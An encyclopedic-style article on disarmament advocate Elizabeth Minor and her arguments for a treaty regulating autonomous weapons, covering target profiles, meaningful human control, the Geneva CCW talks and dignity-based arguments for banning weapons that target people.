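# Elizabeth Minor on banning autonomous weapons and resisting digital dehumanisation

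## Who Elizabeth Minor is and what an autonomous weapon does

Elizabeth Minor is a disarmament researcher and advocate from London who works as Head of Policy at Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Minor argues that governments should negotiate binding rules for weapons that use sensors to determine where and when to apply force. The treaty Minor wants would ban those that target people or that their users cannot meaningfully control, and place duties on anyone who uses the rest. Because a few military powers oppose any such law, Minor wants willing states to write it in a forum where no single government can block them, and to start without the others if necessary.

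### Career

The Forum on the Arms Trade, in its profile *Elizabeth Minor*, lists her degrees in history and comparative politics and her later research posts at Oxford Research Group, a London think tank, and Every Casualty, which began as that think tank's programme on recording deaths in war. Casualty recording means documenting the deaths in a conflict one person or one incident at a time. In *Towards the Recording of Every Casualty*, Minor (2012) expected recorders to document at least the date, place, number of people killed and type of violence for each incident, and to publish their results once it was safe. Recorders get a total by counting the documented deaths, whereas survey researchers estimate one from a sample.

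Minor based the paper on a survey of forty casualty recorders, almost all of them civil society groups and most with fewer than twenty people. The US Institute of Peace, which had given Oxford Research Group a grant, names Minor in *Counting Every Casualty Worldwide* as the principal researcher on the two-year study. Minor's main finding was that people can keep useful records even during intense fighting and under repressive governments, and that later investigators can build on a thin early record. Minor recommended that states collect information on the casualties of any conflict they take part in, publish it and share it with recorders where this endangers nobody. Minor also called on warring parties not to obstruct recorders, and on recorders to agree on joint standards. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, took its definition of casualty recording from a companion collection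 that Minor wrote with colleagues Sloboda and Dardagan.

Article 36, which Minor later joined, welcomed the study in *Comprehensive new study shows casualty recording can and must be done* and linked casualty data to judgements about whether a particular weapon technology is acceptable. This was the organisation's remark, not Minor's.

Article 36 is a small British non-profit that drafts policy on weapons and lobbies governments to adopt it. It is named after an article of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether any new weapon they bring into service would break the law. In *Diplomatic Processes on Killer Robots* (2020), an interview with the Australian disarmament group SafeGround, Minor said the organisation chose the name because campaigners end up doing much of the scrutiny that states ought to do themselves.

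As an adviser there, Minor worked on armed drones, explosive weapons in towns and cities, and the under-representation of women and poorer countries in disarmament meetings. The last of these relates to the later argument about forums. Minor complained to SafeGround that diplomats in Geneva tend to treat the major military powers as the countries whose opinions matter, on a question that will affect every society. Minor also campaigned for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, Minor and colleagues successfully pushed at the negotiating conferences for provisions on helping victims and cleaning up contaminated land.

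Minor moved to Stop Killer Robots in August 2025. Non-governmental organisations formed the coalition in October 2012 and launched it publicly the next year, and it now has more than 300 members. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. Richard Moyes, a director of Article 36 and Minor's closest collaborator on autonomous weapons, later held the same role until 2024. Article 36 sits on the coalition's steering committee, where Minor had represented it, so Minor changed employers but kept much the same position. Minor addressed the Geneva talks for Article 36 on 26 August 2024 and for the coalition on 1 September 2025, a few weeks into the new job. Both statements called for treaty negotiations and a ban on weapons that target people. Both are collective texts that Minor delivered, so the papers under Minor's own name are better evidence of Minor's personal views.

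### The law and the forums

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from fighters and forbids attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians. Minor accepts that this law already covers autonomous weapons, but there is a dispute over whether it is specific enough.

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, which meet in Geneva. The treaty has five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and a sixth could deal with autonomous weapons. Since 2017 the parties have discussed the subject in a Group of Governmental Experts. Minor described the group as the usual Geneva diplomats plus colleagues from their capitals, who may include lawyers and military specialists, meeting for about ten days a year.

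The CCW takes decisions by consensus, which in principle means that the parties look for a result everyone can accept. Minor told SafeGround that in practice any state that disagrees can use the rule as a veto, and that Russia in particular had done so. In 2019 the parties argued at length about how many days to meet in 2020.

In the UN General Assembly in New York, by contrast, every UN member has a seat, including many that never joined the CCW, and a majority can carry a decision, such as opening negotiations or adopting a treaty text. Minor stressed this difference to the British government in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee in April 2023, and added that the Assembly had produced weapons treaties before. A treaty adopted there still binds only the states that choose to join it.

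### How the weapon works

In the same evidence, Minor defined autonomous weapons systems as those that "use sensors to determine where and when force will occur", without a person setting this specifically. The definition rests on a distinction Moyes drew in *Target profiles*, an August 2019 Article 36 discussion paper that Minor cites repeatedly. A person using a rifle, an artillery shell or an ordinary aircraft bomb picks a place and a moment because they believe the target is there. Computers may help with the aim, but someone has settled on "there and then". With the other kind of weapon, the person specifies a type of thing, and the sensors determine the place and the moment. Moyes called this the sensor-analysis-force process.

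A loitering munition illustrates this sequence. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. In *Target profiles and labels*, an episode of Article 36's podcast, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) discussed one that responds to a particular radar signature. Suppose its designers have encoded the signature of a tank.

1. A commander who believes that there are enemy tanks somewhere in a valley launches the munition over it. Nothing after this point requires a person.
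2. The munition's sensors gather radar data from the ground below.
3. Software compares the data with the encoded signature, which is the weapon's target profile.
4. If the data match, the munition dives and explodes. If they do not, it goes on circling.

The commander knows roughly what the munition is for and where it will operate, but cannot know which vehicle it will hit, or exactly where or when. This uncertainty grows with the weapon's time in the air and the size of the valley, because more can change between launch and strike. Minor traces the threat to human control to this uncertainty. Her separate concern is that weapons that target people reduce them to data points.

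The other source of uncertainty is the profile. Minor described it in the podcast as a translation, in which engineers turn a human concept such as "enemy tank" into a pattern of sensor data that a machine can process. Nothing in the pattern corresponds to "enemy", and little corresponds to "tank" beyond the radar signal that a large metal object of a certain shape returns. If a heavy civilian truck drives into the valley an hour after the launch and returns a similar signal, it is a target. Minor raised this risk for loitering munitions, which stay in the air long enough for civilian vehicles to arrive. Missile defence systems, which destroy incoming missiles automatically, have already struck civilian aircraft that fell within their profiles, even though crews switch them on for short periods and under tight limits.

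In a paper for Article 36, Moyes describes two overlapping sets, the things a weapon's user wants to hit and the things that will actually trigger it. Landmines are the crudest example. An anti-personnel mine might go off under anything that presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, including vehicles and people of every kind. Raising the threshold to 150 kilograms makes it an anti-vehicle mine with a narrower profile, but a bus will still set it off as surely as an armoured car. A profile based on the heat of vehicle engines has the same defect. Moyes concluded that a commander has to know what else falls within the profile, since such a weapon might be tolerable in an empty desert but disastrous on a road that civilians share with an army.

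Engineers can tighten the profile so that fewer other objects match it, but Moyes explained in the podcast that a very exact profile also misses real tanks, such as one standing at an odd angle or in the shade of a tree. These munitions are expensive, and an army that fires one at a column of tanks does not want it to drop harmlessly to the ground because the match was slightly off. The people who build and buy the weapons therefore have a reason to leave the profile somewhat loose. Minor noted that some governments had proposed extra programming to prevent a weapon from hitting an ambulance or a civilian car, and she took the proposal as a sign that they expected the problem to arise.

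Those governments still have a serious argument. Better sensors and software might produce fewer false matches than today's weapons do, and so kill fewer civilians. When the podcast's host put this to Minor, Minor answered that precision does not guarantee less harm, since a guided 2,000-pound bomb can land exactly where its user wants and still destroy an entire building. That is true, but it concerns blast, while the governments' claim is about whether fewer trucks would be misidentified as tanks. Moyes gave a better reply later in the same conversation. Developers who build a profile by machine learning can test that it identifies tanks reliably, but they have much more trouble finding out what else it identifies as a tank, because no set of trials covers everything a weapon might encounter outdoors. A good score on tanks therefore leaves the rate of false matches in a real valley largely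 unknown. The rate may not be high, but a government that promises a low one needs evidence that is hard to get.

### Where the definition stops

Minor's definition is deliberately wide. It includes landmines and missile defence systems that have existed for decades, though Minor does not propose to ban everything it covers. In *Laws for LAWS*, Minor (2023) presented the newer weapons as an extension of the older ones, with longer flights, larger areas of operation and more complicated target profiles. Other participants in the Geneva talks have preferred much narrower definitions. Germany, for instance, proposed covering only systems able to work without pre-defined goals, which Moyes took to mean weapons that create their own target profiles.

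Australia held that it was premature to support a ban before states had agreed on a definition. Minor told SafeGround that definitions are political, that states settle them while negotiating a treaty, and that demanding one first can take up a great deal of time. Her argument has considerable merit, but the broad approach also has a drawback. As Moyes acknowledged, some governments are probably wary of a broad category because they fear it could affect weapons they already own. An assurance that most of these weapons would stay legal will do little to reassure them until someone has written down which ones.

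The disagreement over the word "lethal" is a smaller version of the same dispute. The CCW's official subject is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and Minor has tried for years to have the adjective removed. Death is a possible result of using a weapon, not a feature of the weapon. The munition over the valley goes through the same four steps whether it kills a tank's crew or wrecks a tank that the crew has abandoned. Minor (2025), in *Code and Conflict*, added that lethality is not a category in international humanitarian law, and that support for keeping the word reflects a preference for rules that restrict fewer weapons. In 2023 the word was Minor's only serious complaint about the working definition that the United States and Britain had endorsed, which was otherwise close to Minor's own. That definition covered weapons that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets "with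 lethal force" without further input from the operator.

By September 2025, the draft under discussion in Geneva included a clarification that the word did not limit which weapons the talks covered. Delivering Stop Killer Robots' statement *Box I* (2025) that month, Minor welcomed the clarification and asked states to drop the word altogether once they began to negotiate a treaty.

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition, because a person still has to order the strike. Article 36 accepted this boundary in August 2024, in an intervention it published with *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024), but warned that such decision-support systems were reportedly already contributing to serious harm to civilians. Minor has since argued that if an officer approves a machine-generated list of targets too fast to consider any of them, the result differs little from an autonomous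 attack.

It is harder to establish how far armies have begun to use the newer autonomous weapons, because an outsider who watches a drone strike usually cannot tell whether a person chose the target. In a statement for Article 36 in August 2024, Minor referred to reports of autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine. Nine months later, in *Code and Conflict*, Minor wrote more cautiously that public information suggested people were still directly selecting the targets, even with drones whose makers advertised autonomous features, and that the new generation of weapons had not yet come into widespread use. By August 2026 the Stop Killer Robots coalition was telling governments without qualification that autonomous weapons had reached the battlefield. It gave Ukraine as the example in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing that lists Minor as its contact.

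## Meaningful human control and the case for new law

Most of the treaty Minor wants follows from the requirement that people keep meaningful human control over any autonomous weapons system they use. Article 36 introduced this phrase to the debate and spent years working out what it should cover. Article 36 (2016) proposed that control needs predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, human judgement and a chance to intervene in time, and some standard of accountability. The organisation conceded that this list did not specify how much control is enough. Minor and Moyes applied the idea to target profiles in a chapter for a book from FUNAG, a foundation attached to Brazil's foreign ministry.

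Minor gave the House of Lords committee a more practical version of this requirement in April 2023. Under it, users must understand well enough what effects a system will have where they use it, including which unintended objects fit its target profile. They must also limit how long and over what area it operates, so that they can apply the law to what it does. Minor left out the ability to intervene, so a commander could meet the requirement as worded with a munition that nobody can recall, provided the commander knew the area and the target profile and had set a short enough flight.

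iPRAW, an international research panel on autonomous weapons, told the Geneva talks that limits on time and space may help a commander contain the harm a system does, but do not make the system more predictable. A commander who confines a munition to a small area without knowing what else there matches its target profile still risks hitting something unintended, though the potential harm is smaller.

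### An illustration in numbers

In an example with invented figures, the tank-seeking munition from the previous section searches an area where 0.02 civilian vehicles per square kilometre match its target profile at the start, and another 0.001 per square kilometre arrive each hour. The expected number of matching civilian vehicles it meets is then the area in square kilometres multiplied by (0.02 + 0.001 × hours).

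| Search | Present at launch | Arriving later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² for 1 hour | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 100 km² for 6 hours | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 km² for 24 hours | 20 | 24 | 44 |

The duty of distinction is manageable in the smallest search. If matching civilian vehicles are scattered at random, there is roughly one chance in five that any will turn up. The commander can first send a drone to look over the 10 square kilometres and, if there is a truck, wait for it to leave. Nobody can do that for 1,000 square kilometres over a whole day, and more than half of the 44 vehicles arrived after the commander made the decision.

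Proportionality means weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A single munition explodes only once, so the expected harm depends on the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle. Suppose each search area contains four enemy tanks and the munition is equally likely to hit any matching object. Under the same order, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is about 4 per cent in the smallest search area and over 90 per cent in the largest.

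Most of that difference comes from the area. With these figures, extending the time from one hour to 24 only about doubles the number of vehicles met, although time would matter more on busier roads. A commander who had these figures could do the calculation and call off the attack, but in practice nobody is likely to have them, because the 0.02 depends on false matches, which developers struggle to measure.

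### Two tiers of rules

Minor's proposed treaty would turn the requirement into law through a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and placing positive obligations on the use of all others. Article 36 (2024) summarised this approach in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. Users would have to understand a system sufficiently, including what triggers it. They would also have to assess the setting and limit the area and duration of use enough to apply existing law meaningfully. The treaty would ban any system that nobody could use in line with these duties. It would separately ban weapons that target people, whatever degree of control their users have.

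Missile defence systems would stay lawful under the proposed treaty because their crews know what will trigger them and can set where and for how long they run. The treaty would make these existing habits legal duties. Article 36 aimed its rules at the process by which people and machines arrive at a strike, rather than at a list of forbidden technologies, because the same armed drone can be under an operator's control on one mission and take its targets from a separate computer and sensors on the next. This is sensible, but it makes the treaty harder to police than a landmine ban, since an inspector who finds a drone in a warehouse learns little about how its owner uses it.

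Britain's defence ministry had already declared that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. Minor welcomed this in the Lords evidence, said the phrase meant much the same as meaningful human control, and asked the government to explain it by answering twelve questions Moyes had set out in 2019.

Five of them ask whether Britain would accept a particular kind of weapon or use:

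- a weapon that identifies people as targets from biometric data;
- a weapon that picks out groups by perceived race, gender or age;
- a weapon whose target characteristics can change after activation without a person certifying the change;
- a weapon whose users know what it is meant to hit but not which physical signals it will react to, as can happen with machine learning;
- use by people who do not know what else it might identify as a target.

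The other seven concern whether certain duties are reasonable. Users would take full responsibility for checking the risk to civilians. They would control where and for how long the weapon searches, set the number of strikes in each attack, and understand what kind of force the weapon applies. They would make their legal judgement soon enough before the strike that it remains relevant. If a weapon will attack both certain civilian and certain military objects, they would keep it away from places where the two are mixed.

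These questions are the most useful part of the evidence, because a minister could answer each with yes or no. The question about machine learning is awkward for Minor's side too. Answering "unacceptable" means the treaty rules out many of the image-recognition systems that armies now want, while answering "acceptable" means users may launch weapons without knowing what sets them off. Article 36's 2024 submission left the matter open, proposing that states first agree the general rule and then test a machine-learned tank profile against it.

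### Whether existing law is enough

In *Laws for LAWS*, Minor found that governments agreed on much of the substance. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed a two-tier approach. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea submitted a paper of "good practices" that included limits on target types and on an operation's duration, area and scale. Minor pointed out that these were close to the obligations other countries wanted in a treaty. That October the United States and Britain also joined a statement by 70 states that endorsed banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulating the rest. The main dispute with both governments is therefore whether any of this should become law.

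Their case begins with the fact that international humanitarian law already binds every weapon. Nobody in Geneva seriously contests this, and it appears in the rolling text, the draft elements of an instrument, which the Dutch chair of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) revised from 2024 to 2026. In the December 2025 version, the group also provisionally agreed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). On this view, a commander who sends a munition over 1,000 square kilometres for a day, knowing that it will probably hit a truck, already breaks the law. They argue that armies lack only know-how, which armies can put into manuals and revise as the technology changes, much faster than a hundred governments can amend a treaty.

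The other half of the case is strategic. In its 2024 reply to the Lords committee, the British government described a possible treaty as "a threat to UK defence interests" and a tool for adversaries. Minor (2024), in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, quoted the phrase and objected that such language damages respect for international law in general. The government's worry deserves a better answer. If Britain trained its crews to observe the treaty's limits and Russia ignored them, the limits would disadvantage only Britain, and outsiders would struggle to prove what Russia had done.

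In the Lords evidence, Minor made three replies to the first half of the case. One was that the law gives no guidance on how large an area a single attack may cover or how long it may last. This is correct, and it matters because commanders apply the rules to each attack. If a day-long search of a province counts as one attack, the commander must make a single judgement at launch that covers everything the munition encounters. Minor's treaty would not set numerical limits either, since it requires only "sufficient" ones. But it would add a separate duty to set limits, which a commander could breach even if every truck escaped by luck. Existing law reaches the same result less directly, through the general duty to take precautions.

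Minor also argued that legal judgement weakens as autonomy grows, because people decide with less understanding of where, when and to what the weapon will apply force. The table supports this. But the UK government could accept the point and reply that existing law therefore already forbids the largest searches. The argument shows that such attacks are hard to carry out lawfully, and would need a further premise to show that states need a new law.

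Minor's remaining reply is that states do not agree on how the law applies to these weapons, so one army may treat the 100-square-kilometre search as lawful and another may not. This is her strongest reply, and the final Geneva session produced fresh evidence for it. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, Türkiye was ready to join consensus on the group's report only on certain understandings. One was that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law. Another was that the word "must" bound each state only as far as its own obligations went, and Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. If the existing law were as clear as its defenders suggest, a government would have little need for so many reservations about a summary of it.

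*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* (2025), an article for the American Society of International Law, likewise found gaps in specificity and enforcement. A treaty could make the law much more specific, but enforcement would probably remain as weak as it is for the rest of the law of war.

Minor answered the strategic objection by arguing that standards will develop anyway, and that if Britain stays out, those who use the weapons, including its adversaries, will set them through practice, resulting in a race to the bottom. This is not very convincing as a prediction about Russia. Minor wrote in 2025 that neither Russia nor the United States would accept any international regulation in the near future, and noted that some countries had considered leaving the landmine and cluster munition treaties or had begun to leave. Minor thought these moves might be more about signalling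 than strategy, but they suggest that even scrupulous states can abandon a weapons treaty once they feel threatened.

A better answer is that the British government already calls uncontrolled weapons unacceptable as a matter of policy, so it would give up little by promising not to use them. The objection still partly applies to the positive obligations, because British officers would have to document and observe limits that an enemy could ignore.

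Good practice and a treaty can also coexist. Blanchard argued in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the dispute over whether to have a treaty has held up regulation. American diplomats said in 2022 that voluntary standards would not rule out a later treaty, and Minor replied that the reverse was also true. But good practice needs governments that want to share it, and by May 2025 Minor placed the United States with Russia, India and Israel in the small group opposed to legal regulation. The United States still opposed a binding instrument in March 2026.

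Britain's position has moved less than Minor hoped. In a July 2024 briefing, Minor reminded the new Labour government that its defence secretary had promised, in opposition, to lead moves at the UN for new arms controls covering AI. Ten months later Minor still grouped Britain with the states that broadly accept two tiers, disagree about making them law and are wary of any forum outside Geneva. British diplomats worked on the drafting in the last session of 2026, but this did not commit Britain to a treaty. A UN transcript of the session records another delegation's support for a British proposal to keep the word "can" in the description of the weapons.

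### The charge of vagueness and the Geneva wording

Critics of the word "meaningful" have a point, and some of them want strict rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, warned that a single standard of control would be either too strict or too permissive. Milder control might be enough for some defensive weapons, or for weapons in very limited settings. They recommended rules that vary with the case but rest on shared legal and ethical principles.

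Minor's requirement already varies to some extent, since what counts as sufficient understanding depends on the weapon and the place. As a result, it settles only the clear cases. A search of 10 square kilometres for an hour probably meets the requirement, and a search of 1,000 for a day does not. Two conscientious officers might well disagree about the 100-square-kilometre search, with its 2.6 civilian vehicles. Proportionality has the same weakness, since no treaty specifies how much harm is "excessive", but military lawyers still work with it. The word "meaningful" is vague, but the twelve questions are much less so, which is a reason to write the answers into the treaty instead of relying on the phrase "meaningful human control".

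Governments in Geneva chose terms other than "meaningful human control". An early draft of the rolling text used "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", which Article 36 (2024) treated as another name for meaningful human control. "Human judgement and control" later replaced it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) also put the substance ahead of the term. "Context-appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that delegations were still debating what the new phrase meant in September 2025.

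The December 2025 version covers a good part of what Minor asked for:

| Minor's requirement | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users understand the system and its setting | States "should" ensure this through testing, training and guidance |
| Users know what else matches the target profile | No explicit requirement |
| Users limit area and duration | States "should" limit both, along with target types and the number of engagements |
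| No systems beyond human control | No ban in those terms, but a ban on use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires |

Other measures in the draft go beyond Minor's short list. Under these measures, states should make sure that people can switch the weapon off in good time or that it disables itself, and that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. They should also restrict it to military objects within a defined perimeter.

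The most serious omission is a duty to know about false matches. States are to ensure that operators understand a weapon's "capabilities and limitations", which could be read strictly to include that duty, but could also be read loosely enough that a good test score on tanks would satisfy it. Earlier wording went a little further, and Human Rights Watch objected that the chair had deleted a call for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegation at the final session welcomed the introduction of similar terms.

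The explicit ban on uncontrolled weapons had also gone by December 2025. A November 2024 draft, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. In February 2025, Article 36 (2025) praised the proposed rules for combining obligation with prohibition. By December, the wording was that human judgement and control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it. The remaining ban, on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit, serves much of the same purpose, but its scope depends on what existing law requires, and governments disagree about that.

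In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reported further complaints from an online consultation in January 2026. The draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training, and it let states keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. It also lacked a ban on targeting people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) asked for that ban in August, along with a rule limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A tank always meets this test, but a civilian truck becomes a lawful target only because of how someone is using it, which a radar signature does not reveal.

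The chair moved human judgement and control out of the part of the draft that restates existing law and into the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. This helps Minor's argument because it makes human judgement and control look like an addition to the law, which Türkiye denied they were in September. Türkiye also insisted that the wording did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Minor could accept this, since Article 36's own rules would allow a missile defence system to fire without an operator approving each shot.

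By then the phrase had changed again, to "control and human judgement". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier word order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. The chair also put on record that a weapon remains covered if its users give it a class of targets and the weapon determines which members of the class to attack. The munition in the valley is therefore covered, but a weapon sent against a particular formation its users had identified may not be.

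The group adopted its report that evening. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report understated the progress states had made but gave them enough to start negotiating. The subtitle of EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", fits Türkiye's reservations. The wording is not binding, and Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) that the treaty's parties could not agree in November on a mandate to turn it into law.

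## The ban on weapons that target people, and digital dehumanisation

A careful army could comply with every rule on human control and still use a weapon that targets people. Minor would ban such weapons even then. The rolling text contains no such ban, which depends more heavily on a moral argument than any other part of the treaty Minor proposes.

### What the ban would cover

Minor (2024), in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, called for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, both those that react to the presence of any person and those that pick out particular people or groups, whether by design or through how they are used. Minor had given examples in a podcast episode, *Machines not targeting people* by Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021). A weapon whose target profile is a human heat shape would fire at anyone, while one that relies on biometrics could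 target a named individual or people who share a physical feature.

Vehicles and buildings with people inside fall under the treaty's other rules. The tank-seeking munition described earlier would therefore stay lawful if its users kept control of it, even though it kills the crew. Minor explained that this ban should draw a moral line specifically against machines that sense people and reduce them to objects.

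The rule therefore depends on what engineers programmed the weapon to target, not on who dies. That makes it fairly easy to apply, but it gives odd results in borderline cases. A munition set to find motorcycles senses a vehicle, though in practice it would mostly kill riders, so negotiators would have to decide explicitly whether the ban covers it. A munition that homes in on one man's phone also senses an object, but Minor's wording probably covers it, since the phone matters only because of its owner.

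The campaign calls the underlying wrong digital dehumanisation, a term Minor also uses. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) defines it as reducing people to data, then using that data to make decisions or take actions that affect them badly. The definition covers much more than weapons. In the podcast, Minor mentioned policing, employment and credit scores, and described drawing a line against algorithmic killing as the minimum.

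### The arguments for a ban

In the podcast, Moyes made the central argument that because the weapon only matches data to a profile, nobody recognises the person it kills as a fellow human being. He thought this wronged soldiers as much as civilians, which is why Article 36 wants a blanket ban. Minor added that the usual worries about automated force, such as who answers for a death, are most acute when a system acts directly on a particular person's life.

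Minor also stressed the problem of bias. Face recognition makes more errors with women and people of colour, and people build their society's prejudices into the systems they design. Moyes expected such weapons to reinforce crude labels, because some armies already presume that men of a certain age are fighters. The Stop Killer Robots briefing similarly warns that a system might mistake disabled people's assistive devices for a threat.

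Taken alone, the argument from bias would justify banning only biased systems, and developers could answer it by collecting better data. It also does not apply to a weapon that fires at anyone whose body heat it detects, since that weapon treats everyone alike. But such a weapon cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. An army that wants to use one lawfully near civilians has to make it sort people, and then the problems with labels arise. With this addition, the argument covers almost every use except in places without civilians.

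Another argument for the ban is legal. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight stops being a lawful target, sometimes within seconds. Moyes said that people on the battlefield have to judge this as it happens. Moyes even sees the uncertainty as useful, because it makes them think morally about each case, whereas a target profile settles the answer beforehand.

When Sohrabi asked whether existing law requires the ban, Moyes conceded that it does not straightforwardly do so. Moyes sees the ban mainly as a moral response, and secondly as a precaution against biased data and the gradual weakening of a legal system that relies on human judgement. Minor's 2024 article is vaguer, referring only to "complex challenges" under humanitarian and human rights law. Moyes is probably right, but that means a government satisfied with existing law has no strictly legal reason to accept the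 ban.

Minor and Moyes also liked the ban for its simplicity. A rule against using sensors to target people is clear at once, whereas states would need years to develop a shared interpretation of a duty to limit an attack "sufficiently". Moyes expected the ban to put moral pressure even on states that refused to join the treaty. Minor called it the simplest way to remove some of the sharpest concerns, and wanted states to act while few armies had such weapons. But the ban would be no easier to police than the rest of the treaty, since a software change might turn a drone that targets vehicles into one that targets people.

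### A sentry gun where there are no civilians

Sohrabi tested the argument on the Super Aegis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can technically find and shoot people without human input. According to Sohrabi, one of its engineers said that the original design did not require a person to approve each shot. The manufacturer added that step at the request of customers, who feared the gun might make a mistake.

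Suppose an army installs the gun in a fenced strip of land with no civilians and switches it to automatic. Its users know what sets it off, the strip is small, and they can turn the gun off at night. This might well satisfy the rules on human control, so the separate ban on weapons that target people matters here.

Minor replied that even if everyone in the strip is a soldier, some may be wounded, and the gun would have to identify them. Minor argued that an army cannot hand this kind of legal reasoning to a machine, because the decision always belongs to a human commander. Cameras can perhaps learn to detect raised hands or a body on the ground, but healthy soldiers also lie down to take cover, and wounded ones crawl. A mortar crew shelling the same strip could not see the wounded either, but the gun would single out a wounded man and aim at him.

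Minor also distrusted the premise. Planners sometimes call this kind of area a kill box, and the idea makes civilians responsible for staying out, although the law makes the warring parties responsible for protecting them. Moyes imagined an army dropping leaflets and then no longer caring who was in the area. This objection is persuasive for a town after an evacuation order, but much less so for a border fence that civilians have had no reason to cross for decades.

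Armies had so far chosen not to run such guns in automatic mode, and Minor took this as a sign of an emerging norm. That seems too hopeful, because according to Sohrabi the customers were afraid of errors, and their fear would fade as the sensors improved.

Minor's last reply was that the dehumanisation remains even if no civilian is ever at risk. Only this reply and the one about the wounded soldier remain persuasive in the border fence case.

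### Whether dignity can support the ban

Ordinary weapons do not recognise anyone's humanity either. A crew that fires a shell from several kilometres away may never see the people it kills. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, in The Strategy Bridge, quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who called the demand for dignity "almost bizarre" because no tradition of warfare gives enemies a right to a dignified death. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, attacked objections to the weapons that are based on their not being human. In Heller's view, such weapons make no decisions and only carry out the targeting rules that people gave them.

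Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, have the best reply. They accept that a piloted drone and an autonomous one with the same missile leave the same burnt and torn bodies. They place the wrong in the targeting process, because the autonomous system cannot take in the full range of facts that make a person liable to attack. Soldiers often ignore those facts, but they are at least able to notice them and relent, which the machine cannot do. The dispute continued in a law journal's symposium, which Heller (2025) closed with *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

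This argument fully answers Scharre's point, because it does not depend on any right to a dignified death. It is less convincing when applied to artillery. The gunner is able to weigh a person's moral status but fires at a map reference, judging only that the enemy is there at that moment. That is a judgement about a situation, not about a human being. So either much ordinary shelling also violates dignity, or the sentry gun is wrong for the narrower reason that nobody judges the situation when it fires.

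The narrower reason is easier to defend, but it applies equally to the tank crew, whom Minor's ban does not protect. To justify treating the crew differently, Minor needs the legal argument, which supports the ban better than dignity alone. A tank is a military object whoever is in it, but a person may be a civilian, a fighter or a casualty, and the sensor data may look the same for all three.

A Loyola University New Orleans paper, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, makes the related complaint that dignity is contested and hard to put into practice, and that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity. This is more of a problem for the philosophy than for Minor's rule, because an inspector with access to the software would not need a theory of dignity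 to find out whether its target profile represents people.

The objection that these weapons could save lives is harder to answer. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite a finding that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. If a sensor-based weapon made fewer such mistakes, a blanket ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Renic and Schwarz reply that the promised improvement is speculative, and that systems that learn from error will often cause deaths as they improve. That is a good reason for caution now, but it would no longer hold if the weapons proved more accurate than people. Rosert and Sauer (2019) concluded in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* that campaigners should lead with dignity, because better technology could defeat the argument about civilian harm.

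### What the public thinks

Minor wrote in 2024 that the public perhaps appreciates the affront to dignity better than diplomats do. A 2020 Ipsos poll for campaigners gives this some support. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), 66 per cent of people who opposed the weapons agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Only 42 per cent were concerned about technical failures. But respondents did not have to choose between an autonomous weapon and another way of carrying out the same attack.

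In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 American adults to choose a drone for a UN-mandated strike on a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village (*Algorithmic Aversion?*, 2023). A remote pilot chose the target for one drone, and a computer program chose it for the other. Given no further information, 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when people were told that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and rose another tenfold when the piloted drone was modestly more likely to do so. Taken at face value, these ratios imply that support rose from 7 per cent to around 60 per cent.

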